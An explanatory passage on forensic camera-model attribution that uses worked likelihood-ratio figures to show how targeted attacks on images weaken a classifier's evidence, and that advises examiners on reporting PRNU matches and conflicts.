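A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the evidence more clearly. Suppose a classifier attributes 72% of compressed photographs from camera model A to A, along with 2% of those from other models. The answer "A" is then 36 times as likely for a photograph from model A as for one from another model. Now suppose a targeted attack raises the 2% to 60%. If someone attacked one in ten of the photographs from other models, the classifier would attribute 7.8% of all photographs from those models to A, and the ratio would fall to about 9. If someone attacked all of them, the ratio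 would be 1.2, and the answer would be almost worthless as evidence.

An examiner rarely has grounds for estimating how likely an attack was. They can report that the ratio of 36 is valid only if nobody attacked the photograph, then state which attacks they tested and how far each could lower the ratio. If a detector of attacked images finds nothing, the examiner should report which attacks it can recognise, and should not conclude that the photograph is free of manipulation.

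The examiner should report PRNU results separately, because they concern an individual camera and have their own error rates. If PRNU matches a photograph to a phone but the model classifier indicates a different model, the examiner should report the conflict instead of averaging the two results. A missing PRNU match on a resized or recompressed photograph does not clear the camera's owner, because that processing can remove the match. Where possible, the examiner should ask for the original file and the camera, which may settle questions that a platform's copy cannot.
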